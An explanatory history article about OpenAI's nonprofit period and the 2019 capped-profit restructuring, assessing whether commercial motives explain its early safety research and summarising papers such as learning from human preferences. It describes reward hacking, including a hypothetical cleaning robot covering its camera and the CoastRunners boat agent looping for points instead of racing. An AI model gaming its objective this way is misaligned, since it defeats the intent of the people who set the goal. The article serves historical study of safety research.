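# OpenAI's nonprofit years and the 2019 capped-profit restructuring: what they show about the motives for AI safety research

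## What was OpenAI before March 2019, and why does the date matter?

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. It began in December 2015 as a charity legally named OpenAI, Inc., also called OpenAI Nonprofit, which had no shareholders and sold no products. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors and pay them a return. OpenAI Nonprofit controlled the partnership, and most of the staff moved into it.

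People at OpenAI did safety research, which is work meant to keep AI systems from causing unintended harm, both before and after March 2019. Some historians and critics explain such research at AI companies by commercial interest. OpenAI's charity years seem to be evidence against that explanation, because for three years and three months OpenAI did this work while owing no investor a return. How strong that evidence is depends on what the charity promised, who paid for it and what the law let it do.

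### The founding announcement

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever signed *Introducing OpenAI*, the announcement OpenAI published on 11 December 2015. Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Sutskever had been a prominent machine-learning researcher at Google. The co-chairs were Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups.

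OpenAI's founders described a research company that would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They added that freedom from financial obligations would let its researchers concentrate better on doing good. So the founders thought that investors get in the way of research. OpenAI repeated the phrase in its 2016 application for tax exemption, as the Associated Press found in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It used the phrase again in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), when it registered as a charity in California.

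The announcement says little about safety. The founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much good human-level AI could do, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do if people built or used it incorrectly. They also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". This wording appears in the copy that Conn posted in *OpenAI Announced* (2015) for the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The text now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". One word is weak evidence, but a historian quoting the founders on safety should use the 2015 wording.

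The founders wrote that they expected "to work with companies to research and deploy new technologies". A year later, OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment" and had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit firms. Both statements could be true, since a company can use a charity's research without forming a joint venture with it. But the tax application alone suggests that OpenAI would keep more distance from business than its founders had announced.

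### A billion dollars announced, a fraction received

Nine funders backed OpenAI when it was announced: Altman, Brockman, Musk, the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology firm Infosys, and Y Combinator's research arm. The founders wrote that these funders had together "committed $1 billion", of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

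The figure was chosen partly for appearances. Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). Musk objected by email that they needed a much bigger number to avoid "sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and he offered to cover whatever the others did not provide. The longer version of his email appears in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). OpenAI published this email while Musk was suing it, and it chose which emails to publish. But the email dates from the founding, so it is better evidence than anyone's later memory.

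OpenAI's annual tax returns, which the news organisation ProPublica has collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, give the sums that arrived.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Revenue from program services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $0 |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $0 |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $0 |
| 2019 (whole year) | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | $0 |

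Contributions from 2016 to 2018 came to about $97 million, just under a tenth of the announced $1 billion. The 2019 return covers the whole year, so it doesn't show how much came in before March. Expenses dropped that year, presumably because OpenAI LP took over most of the staff and their costs. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) puts total cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk.

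In the same post, OpenAI also listed computing credits and discounts of $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. OpenAI did not date these, and a discount is worth less than its face value to a buyer who would never have paid full price. Still, their stated value was over $100 million, nearly as much as all the cash donations.

The amount Musk gave OpenAI was disputed in his lawsuit. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, put it at $38 million, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure of "less than $45M". According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, Musk had claimed in a 2023 post that he gave $100 million. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about the difference between what he had promised and what he had paid.

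A modest budget had seemed enough at first. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing, and that large computing clusters helped but played "a less important role". The email, from OpenAI's collection of early correspondence with Musk, supports OpenAI's much later explanation that a charity had looked like the right form because a laboratory that depends on ideas mainly needs good people. By OpenAI's account, its leaders concluded in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing, and they began to discuss a for-profit arm. The charity could not find that much money. At the end of 2018 its assets exceeded its debts by $2.2 million, or about two weeks' spending at that year's rate.

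### What a nonprofit may and may not do

A nonprofit may legally take in more than it spends, as OpenAI did in 2016 and 2017, but it may not pay the surplus to owners or insiders. Lawyers and economists call this restriction the nondistribution constraint.

OpenAI Nonprofit accepted the constraint in its certificate of incorporation, which it filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and later attached to its California registration. Under the certificate, no part of its income or assets may benefit any director, officer or other private person. If the charity closes, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another charity or to a government for public use. The certificate also rules out capital stock, so outsiders could give or lend OpenAI Nonprofit money, as Altman did with a $10 million loan, but could not buy a share of its future profits.

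The constraint applies to surplus and still allows reasonable salaries. OpenAI's bylaws required the board to find the pay of its top officers "just and reasonable", which left a good deal of room for high pay. In 2016 OpenAI paid Sutskever $1.9 million and the research scientist Ian Goodfellow about $808,000, according to the tax returns on ProPublica's page. By 2018 the highest figure was $541,667, for the researcher John Schulman. Nobody at OpenAI Nonprofit held equity in it, but some of its researchers were paid very well and could have had a financial interest in keeping their jobs.

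The IRS recognised OpenAI as a charity in November 2016, effective from the day of its incorporation, so donors could deduct their gifts from their taxes. They received no ownership in exchange, and OpenAI kept "complete control and discretion" over how the gifts were used unless the board decided otherwise. A large donor could still exert strong pressure by ceasing to give. OpenAI says that Musk withheld funding during the for-profit talks of late 2017 and that Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries and operations. This is only OpenAI's side of the dispute, but any charity that depends on a few rich people is vulnerable in this way.

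OpenAI Nonprofit's board chose its own successors. The bylaws provided for one to seven directors and made those directors the only members with the right to elect or remove a director. In a company, investors who dislike how managers spend money on research can replace the directors or sell their shares. OpenAI Nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors answered to each other, the tax authority and the state officials who supervise charities.

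None of this barred OpenAI from doing business. A charity may earn revenue within limits set by tax law, and the annual return has separate lines for services, royalties, rent and sales of goods. OpenAI entered zeros for services because it was not earning revenue from them at the time, although the law allowed it to. A charity may also sign contracts with companies. OpenAI's bylaws even allowed deals with firms in which its directors had a financial interest, provided that disinterested directors approved them knowing the facts, or that the terms were fair. OpenAI reported conflict-of-interest transactions on its returns for both 2016 and 2017.

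A nonprofit may also own a business. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel of New York University and John Coates of Harvard, testified in 2026 that they saw no issue with OpenAI's for-profit entity, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

OpenAI had to compete for staff even as a charity, and the founders knew that its nonprofit status could attract people, as its salaries did. In the announcement they wrote that they believed the goal and the structure were right, and that they hoped this would matter most "to the best in the field". This recruitment pitch may have been sincere, but it shows that being a nonprofit had some competitive value to OpenAI from the first day.

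### Safety research and the commercial explanation

In 2016 OpenAI told the IRS that it aimed to build a robot for housework. Suppose the robot's designers reward it whenever its camera picks up no mess. The robot can earn the reward by tidying the room or by covering the camera. Covering the camera would meet the target exactly but leave the room dirty. Much safety research deals with this gap between the goal designers write down and the result people want. One technique, learning from human preferences, trains a system on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better, so nobody has to write the goal as a formula.

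A robot that covers its camera is a nuisance, but a mistaken goal in an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, could do harm that people are unable to reverse. The founders did not use the term AGI in their announcement, but they wrote that AI would in the extreme case reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task. By December 2024 OpenAI was describing the same ambition in economic terms, defining AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work".

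The commercial explanation is that AI companies do safety research because it serves their business. If this is correct, such research should appear where a company gains from it and shrink where the company does not.

### Why historians look at March 2019

Historians can rarely test this kind of claim, because most companies have investors from the start. OpenAI seems to offer an earlier period without them. In March 2019 it became able to take on investors, while keeping its name, many of its people and its subject of research. Its safety research before that date cannot have been a response to shareholders, because it had none. If the research then changed, the new investors are an obvious possible cause.

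In a December 2024 post, OpenAI described its early years in terms that suit this reading: "We had no products, no business, and no commercial revenue." OpenAI was arguing for another restructuring at the time and had reasons to stress how far it had come. The tax returns support the claim about revenue. The claim of "no business" is harder to judge, because it depends on whether "business" means returns for investors, products on sale, or anything that helps an organisation recruit, raise money and look good.

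It also depends on what the leaders were planning. A central question in Musk's lawsuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk seeks up to $134B from OpenAI and Microsoft*, was whether OpenAI gained reputation, recruits and tax benefits from its nonprofit form while its leaders intended all along to turn commercial. The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so that question has no legal answer. It matters a great deal to historians, because people who expect investors next year may already be working with those investors in mind.

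The March 2019 restructuring was also only one of several steps in OpenAI's commercialization. OpenAI LP began as a capped-profit company, in which investors and employees could receive returns up to an agreed multiple and anything beyond that would go to OpenAI Nonprofit. The first investors came in 2019 and the first product in 2020, so for about a year OpenAI had only its research to show investors. If products, rather than shareholders, are the suspected influence on its safety research, 2020 is the more relevant date.

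| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | The founders announce OpenAI Nonprofit. |
| Mid-2017 | Researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind publish work on learning from human preferences, while OpenAI's leaders discuss a for-profit arm. |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves the board. |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter, a statement of principles. |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP, with capped returns. |
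| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion. |
| June 2020 | OpenAI launches its first commercial product, which lets other firms' software use its language models. |
| October 2025 | OpenAI turns the for-profit into a public benefit corporation and drops the cap on returns. |
| May 2026 | A jury finds that Musk sued too late, and the judge agrees. |

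## What would the nonprofit years have to show to count against a commercial explanation?

The safety research OpenAI did as a nonprofit counts against a commercial explanation only to the extent that the explanation would make such research unlikely. Critics have pointed to investors, products and wider business interests as motives, and the nonprofit years are much stronger evidence against some of these explanations than others.

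### Three commercial explanations

The narrowest commercial explanation is that safety research exists because investors expect returns. If that is right, OpenAI should have done almost no safety research from 2016 to 2018. Few critics seem to rely on this explanation alone, and those who write about money and AI safety usually treat shareholders as one pressure among several.

In the product version of the commercial explanation, safety research exists because products need it to sell. Jessica Dai argued something close to this in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023). "Alignment" usually means the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Dai looked at learning from human preferences, which by 2023 was a standard way to turn a raw language model into a usable chatbot, and remarked that companies had long done the same thing with focus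 groups. She wrote that, because of financial incentives, alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes this line as a criticism of the companies behind the most widely used models.

Dai also wrote that she thought most people at OpenAI were genuinely interested in the work, and that an organisation's objectives can differ from those of its members. So proving that OpenAI's early researchers were sincere would not refute her. Safety research with no product in view would count more strongly against the product version of the explanation. OpenAI sold nothing until June 2020, so if this version is right, it should have done little safety research from 2016 to 2018, or the research should have suited products its leaders already had in mind.

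The broad version of the commercial explanation also counts expected future revenue, recruitment and reputation. A charity without customers still needs staff, donors and good press, so a critic who holds this version can expect safety research at any date, especially where outsiders will see and admire it. Brian Merchant made a case of this kind in his Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI?* (2023), writing that OpenAI's nonprofit background gave it a "halo of respectability" because journalists and scientists treated it as a research institution and examined it less closely. In his view, the result was the same whether or not OpenAI had planned to become a for-profit company.

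The journalist Karen Hao reached a harsher view in *Empire of AI* (Penguin Random House, 2025). When she began covering OpenAI in 2019, she thought its people were the good guys. By the time she spoke to Big Think about the book, she believed that Musk and Altman had "an egotistical motive" from the start, because they wanted to dominate AI in Google's place. She said they dropped the nonprofit form when it got in the way. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'* summarises her as arguing that OpenAI's mission serves "to rally talent and capital".

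The broad version of the commercial explanation includes recruiting talent and raising capital, but wanting to beat Google is not the same as wanting to make money, since a person can want to beat Google while running a charity. If the broad version covers every kind of ambition, almost nothing OpenAI did could count against it, and it is no longer a claim about commerce. It is testable only if critics restrict it to motives that would have helped OpenAI as a business.

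| Version | What it implies for 2016 to 2018 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | Almost no safety research | Any substantial safety research that began before leaders expected investors |
| Product | Little safety research, or research suited to planned products | Substantial research with no foreseeable use in a product |
| Broad | Visible safety research that helps with hiring, fundraising or reputation | Costly research that outsiders would not notice or reward |

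Much of the press criticism concerns what executives say about danger. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) raised the same suspicion about system cards, the documents in which companies voluntarily describe a model's training, failures and safety breaches. It suggested that frightening ones may be "the best advertising money can't buy".

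These critics may well be right about companies with chatbots to sell, but evidence about marketing in 2023 or 2026 is weak evidence about research budgets in 2016. OpenAI had no product to advertise then, and it had to pay its safety researchers out of donations, whereas an executive can predict catastrophe in an interview without spending anything.

### The case for conviction

People who attribute the early work to conviction can point out that the worry is older than the company. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines smarter than people could escape human control. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, Altman had no AI laboratory to promote when he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

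The largest technology companies mostly played down the danger of AI. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. These responses are good evidence against the claim that talk of danger is always good for business. They are weaker evidence against the broad version of the commercial explanation, because Facebook had an established business to protect from regulators, while OpenAI was a newcomer that had to give researchers a reason to choose it over Google.

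The best evidence of sincere belief may come from Hao, because it cuts against her general argument. She at first took the talk of doom and utopia for rhetoric that helped companies consolidate power. While reporting, she met people whose voices trembled as they described AI killing their families. She concluded that many of them believed what they said, though she thinks living in an echo chamber helped convince them.

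A founder can also have both sincere and commercial motives. In June 2015 Altman said publicly that AI would probably end the world, but that people would build some great companies first. A founder may hire safety researchers because he fears AI, and also be pleased that hiring them impresses other recruits. To show that commerce explains the research, a critic has to show that the founder would not have hired them without the business benefit, which could be true even if his fear is sincere.

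### Whether, how much and on what

Commercial motives might explain why an organisation does safety research at all, how much it does, or which problems it works on. Evidence from a period without investors bears mainly on the first of these. If OpenAI did safety research while it had no investors, then such research does not require investors. Once investors arrive, they could still have a large effect on how much research is done and on which problems.

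Safety research that began out of conviction could also continue for commercial reasons once there are investors. Suppose a charity's founders start a safety team because they are worried, and later bring in shareholders who keep the team because it reassures customers. Historians can learn a good deal from the nonprofit years about why the research began, but almost nothing about why it continued after investors arrived.

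The nonprofit years offer no clear benchmark for the amount of safety spending, because nobody knows how much OpenAI would have spent on safety in 2018 if it had had investors. Safety might have received a smaller share of a much larger budget. Historians who compare the years before and after March 2019 should therefore look at the share of effort that went to safety separately from the total amount of safety work.

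Commercial influence is easiest to see in the choice of problems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers by topic. The papers were published between January 2022 and July 2024 by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback, and 24% were about models' inner workings. None were about the safety of several AI systems interacting, or about keeping an AI system harmless when its developer cannot trust it.

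Delaney and colleagues then asked how each kind of research might benefit companies commercially, through reputation, compliance with regulation, or more useful systems. Human feedback fits well, since it makes chatbots both more helpful and less likely to insult people. But this does not prove that companies chose the subject for its commercial benefits. Delaney and colleagues counted only published papers and deliberately left out the values of staff and leaders. Researchers who had believed in human feedback since 2017 would have produced many of the same papers.

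According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), economic incentives may also keep AI companies from thoroughly studying, or publicising, findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. A laboratory with nothing on sale has less to lose from such findings. If OpenAI shifted its research after 2020 towards problems customers would pay to have solved and away from those that would alarm them, that would support the product version of the commercial explanation, even though the research began before OpenAI had a product.

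All of these comparisons depend on what counts as safety research. *Safetywashing* (2024) uses the term for presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety, and notes that work by safety teams or famous safety researchers often gets labeled as safety research by default. A count of papers from OpenAI's safety team could therefore overstate how much safety research took place at both the charity and the company that followed.

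### Why profit can push both ways

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three OpenAI researchers, explained why investors can both pay for safety and lead companies to neglect it. It came out four months after OpenAI announced its for-profit partnership. The paper began with the reasons a company that cared only about money would still spend something on safety. Customers who can tell a safe product from a dangerous one will pay more for the safe one. Accidents damage a company's reputation, expose it to lawsuits and may bring stricter regulation.

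These incentives are weaker for AI than for most products. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and sometimes its makers can't either. Many of the harms fall on people who never bought the product. For example, a court system may buy a biased algorithm that keeps someone in jail. The threat of paying damages also deters a company less when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns, because it can't pay more than that.

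Competition also adds a reason to hurry. Suppose several companies are building similar systems and each would much rather finish first than second. If one skips a month of safety testing, it gains on the others, which gives them a reason to skip the month too. If they all do, they finish in roughly the same order as they would have anyway, but with more dangerous systems. Economists call this a collective action problem, because every company would have preferred that they all test, but none could bring that about by acting alone.

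The argument made by Askell and colleagues depends on a real advantage to finishing first, and they acknowledged that latecomers sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. They treated companies as purely profit-driven only to examine a "worst case scenario", and said they did not find that assumption plausible. The paper is theoretical, so it shows how profit could affect safety but does not measure its effect at OpenAI. The researchers also worked for a company that had just begun to seek investors, which gave them a reason to be charitable about corporate motives.

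Their claim that motives other than profit will rarely push against responsible development looks doubtful in OpenAI's case. Rivalry is one such motive, and it encourages haste. If Hao is right that the founders wanted to overtake Google, OpenAI had a reason to rush even as a charity. Musk's 2015 complaint about "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook suggests that he was comparing OpenAI with them before it had announced anything.

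A change in the amount of safety research after 2019 is hard to interpret, because a critic could explain a rise by saying that customers wanted reliable systems and a fall by saying that competitors were catching up. If either result counts as confirmation, the commercial explanation isn't being tested. To test it, the critic has to make a specific prediction in advance, for instance that a company with products will fix the failures its customers can see and neglect harms to everyone else.

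### The hoop test and the smoking gun

Many historians and political scientists use process tracing to explain events that happened only once. The method tests explanations against detailed evidence from within a single case, and two of its tests are useful here. An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing does not prove it. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town on the night of the murder, but so were thousands of innocent people. Passing a smoking-gun test is strong proof of an explanation, but failing does not rule it out, since a murderer may have thrown the gun away. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, formally describes passing a hoop test as necessary for sustaining a hypothesis and passing a smoking-gun test as sufficient.

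If safety research exists only because investors expect returns, a laboratory without investors should not do any. OpenAI had no investors during its nonprofit years, yet its staff published safety research, so the investor version of the commercial explanation fails. The only serious defence is that OpenAI's leaders already expected investors and were preparing for them. According to OpenAI, discussions of a for-profit arm began in early 2017, so research that its staff began in 2016 is harder to explain this way than research from 2018.

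The product version of the commercial explanation faces a similar test and can survive it in a similar way, since leaders can prepare for products as well as for investors. Companies later came to rely on learning from human preferences to make chatbots pleasant to use, but this is poor evidence of such preparation, because a discovery can turn out to be profitable even if nobody made it for profit. Better evidence would be what the researchers and their managers expected at the time.

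The broad version of the commercial explanation easily passes its hoop test, because OpenAI did want recruits, donors and a good reputation. Passing barely supports the explanation, since nearly every research organisation wants these things, including ones whose staff are wholly sincere.

A smoking gun for the broad version might be a 2016 email in which a founder proposes a safety team in order to win recruits from Google. The recruitment pitch in the founding announcement comes fairly close, but it concerns the mission and the nonprofit form, which the founders could have advertised without funding any safety research. A smoking gun for conviction would be a record of leaders accepting a loss for the sake of safety, such as a delayed project or an offended donor, when they had no one to impress.

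Even evidence this good would leave some room for argument. *A p-value for Process Tracing and other N=1 Studies* (2023) points out that one can always imagine another cause for even the strongest smoking-gun evidence. The founder in the imaginary email might have cared about safety and stressed recruitment only because his reader cared about it.

### A worked example

The same research can count heavily against one version of the commercial explanation and barely count against another, and probabilities make it easier to see why. The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. It measures how much the evidence should shift the odds that the claim is true. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

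Suppose the probability of safety research at a laboratory without investors is 0.05 if the investor version is true and 0.6 if it is false. Such research is then 12 times as likely if the investor version is false. A historian who began with odds of three to one in favour of the investor version should, after finding such research, end at four to one against it.

Now suppose the same research has a probability of 0.5 if the broad version is true and still 0.6 if it is false. The research then counts against the broad version by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1, so a historian who began at 3 to 1 in its favour should still favour it by 2.5 to 1.

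| Claim under test | Probability of the research if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio against the claim | Belief in the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor version | 0.05 | 0.6 | 12 to 1 | 8% |
| Investor version, if leaders already expected investors | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| Broad version | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 to 1 | 45% |

The middle row shows that the strength of the evidence depends on the leaders' plans. If they expected investors, safety research is less surprising under the investor version, and so is much weaker evidence against that version.

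The 12 to 1 figure counts against the investor version, but it doesn't support conviction. If the investor version is false, the researchers may have been worried about AI, but they may also have been curious, a donor may have wanted the work done, or the work may have helped with recruitment. The broad version includes recruitment, so the evidence that nearly rules out the investor version leaves the broad version and conviction almost equally likely.

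Multiplying by 12 for every safety paper OpenAI published would also be a mistake. If one decision to hire a safety team led to ten papers, those papers are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

The obvious objection is that the probabilities are made up. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) says the main dispute over Bayes factors in qualitative research is about how to assign a probability to something like an email or a decision. The paper recommends stating every assumption and changing one at a time to see whether the conclusion holds. Changing one assumption here cuts the ratio against the investor version from 12 to 2, so the 12 is too sensitive to quote as a finding. The evidence barely counts against the broad version under any probabilities that reflect a charity's need for recruits and a reputation.

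### One organisation and no control group

In an experiment, researchers would found many AI laboratories, give investors to half of them at random and compare the safety research. But there was only one OpenAI, and nobody can observe what its founders would have done in the same years with shareholders.

The nearest thing to a comparison is DeepMind, which Google has owned since 2014 and whose researchers worked with OpenAI's on learning from human preferences in 2017. So laboratories with and without a profit-seeking owner were doing some of the same safety research at the same time. This is further evidence that safety research did not require investors, and it suggests that investors did not prevent it either. But as Delaney and colleagues note, the founders of both laboratories, like those of Anthropic, counted reducing large-scale risks from AI among their important motives. A better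 comparison would include a laboratory whose founders were not worried about those risks, to see whether business reasons alone led it to do safety research.

Comparing OpenAI before and after the restructuring avoids some of these differences but introduces others. Between 2018 and 2020 OpenAI acquired investors, but it also expanded, lost some staff and hired others, and built much more capable language models. A more capable model creates new safety problems and makes some old ones easier to study, whoever owns the company. If OpenAI's safety research looks different in 2020, the new investors are only one possible reason.

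## What safety research did OpenAI do as a nonprofit, and why?

From 2016 to 2018 a very small group at OpenAI published work on how to give AI systems the right goals. One method, learning from human preferences, had fairly obvious uses in products even then. Two others, debate and iterated amplification, were meant for AI systems far more capable than any that existed, and nobody could have sold either method in 2018. In interviews the researchers said they worried about unreliable systems and rising stakes, and they did not mention customers or revenue as reasons.

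### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

The best-known early safety paper with OpenAI's name on it, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), was largely Google's work. It described five ways a machine-learning system could cause an accident, meaning harm its designers did not intend. Three of its six authors, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, worked at Google Brain, a research group inside Google. Only John Schulman gave OpenAI as his employer. In *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), OpenAI credited Google Brain researchers with leading the paper.

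The paper illustrates the five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. If its designers reward it only for moving a box across the room, it may knock over a vase on the way (negative side effects). If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may cover the mess up (reward hacking). It can't ask about every object, so it has to learn from a few answers to throw out stray candy wrappers but not stray phones (scalable oversight). While still learning, it may push a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration). Cleaning methods it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office (distributional shift).

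A company that sold cleaning robots would want all five problems solved, and Amodei was aware of this. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recorded him explaining that a robot could avoid mistakes by asking its owner about everything, but that "no one would sell any robots to do that". Constant questions might "destroy the economic value of the system". As Amodei described it, at least one of the five problems is partly commercial, because the robot has to be safe without becoming too annoying to use.

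The paper is weak evidence of what nonprofits do, because half its authors worked for Google, one of the most profitable companies in the world. Google also had something to gain from the paper. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) presented the work as part of being "a responsible steward" of a new technology, and Amodei recalled headlines such as "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns". Amodei also said that the press had understood the paper better than he expected, which is some evidence that he didn't write it for good publicity, though Google may have had its own reasons for promoting it.

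OpenAI had no customers for safety research, but some of its donors wanted it. In a post of the same title, Karnofsky (2016), who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recommended the paper as a guide to the research he would be most excited to fund. He disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy. A year later, Amodei named Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, as one of OpenAI's three main donors.

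Amodei joined OpenAI in July 2016. When OpenAI announced his arrival, it mentioned his work on a speech-recognition system first and the safety paper second. Either was a good reason to hire him, so his recruitment doesn't show how much OpenAI's leaders cared about safety.

### A boat race with the wrong score

In December 2016 Amodei and his colleague Jack Clark published a real example of reward hacking. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system that OpenAI's researchers had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers rewarded the system for its score because they assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

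The system found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles, hitting them repeatedly. As it did so, it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It never finished the race, but its score, the measure its designers had chosen, was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

A boat that drives in circles has no commercial value, but the example could be a useful warning to anyone training a system by reward. The post also gave some publicity to Universe, OpenAI's software for training AI systems on large numbers of games and web tasks. In January 2017, Amodei (2017), in *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe*, proposed using Universe to study reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift. For example, a researcher could train a system on one racing game and watch how it misbehaved in another. But Universe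 was hard to use for machine learning, and by July OpenAI was moving away from it.

Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies for badly chosen rewards. A system could imitate human players, or infer from many similar games that the point of a race is usually to finish it. It could also learn from people's judgments of its behaviour, and they thought a very small amount of this feedback might have kept the boat out of the lagoon. They said OpenAI was already exploring all of these approaches.

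The list predates the for-profit talks, which OpenAI says began in early 2017, so the prospect of investors is a poor explanation for the researchers' interest in human feedback. But the list is a plan, which is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, and the post does not show how far the work had gone by then.

OpenAI's researchers also worked on faulty rewards with outsiders. *Inverse Reward Design* had one OpenAI author, and CHAI (2017), a research centre at Berkeley, announced it as a collaboration with OpenAI. The paper proposed that a system should treat its reward only as evidence of what the designer wants. A boat designed this way would treat the score as evidence that its designers cared about racing, and might be less likely to spend the race in a lagoon.

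### Learning from human preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried to do without a written reward. Paul Christiano and Amodei worked on the paper at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. They wanted a method for tasks that people can recognise when they see them done but can't easily describe in a formula or demonstrate themselves, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot.

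The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. A system acts in a game or simulation, at first randomly, and tries to earn as much reward as possible. The reward comes from a second neural network, the reward predictor.
2. The software picks pairs of clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person watches both and chooses the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
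3. The reward predictor adjusts itself to fit the person's choices so far, and its new predictions become the system's new reward.

The difficult step is turning choices into rewards. A person who prefers one clip to another hasn't said how good either of them is. Christiano and colleagues assumed that each clip has a hidden total reward, and that people are more likely to choose the clip with the higher total. If A and B are the totals the predictor currently gives to the first and second clip, then

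P(person prefers the first clip) = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B))

Suppose the predictor gives the first clip a total of 2 and the second a total of 1. The formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers the first. If the person does, the predictor changes little because it was roughly right. It changes more if the person picks the second clip, raising its estimate for the sort of behaviour in that clip and lowering it for the sort in the first. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 102 against 101 also gives 73%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

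People also make mistakes, even when one clip is plainly better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

They tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and hid the real score from the system. The last three tasks below were new and had no official score.

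| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the real score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, better than training on the real score in Enduro, failure to pass the first level of Qbert |
| Robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour |
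| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Worked for much of each game, but changes of background confused the system |

People had to judge less than 1% of what the systems did. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the American minimum wage and $25 in computing. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the researchers spent two hours writing their own formula for a backflip, which produced a less elegant backflip than human feedback did.

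The results have limits. Each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, whereas the comparison curves average several. DeepMind (2017) claimed that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert could be enough to teach a robot new behaviours such as backflips. But according to the paper, the researchers supplied the feedback for all three new behaviours, so the evidence that non-experts can teach a system comes from the tasks that already had scores.

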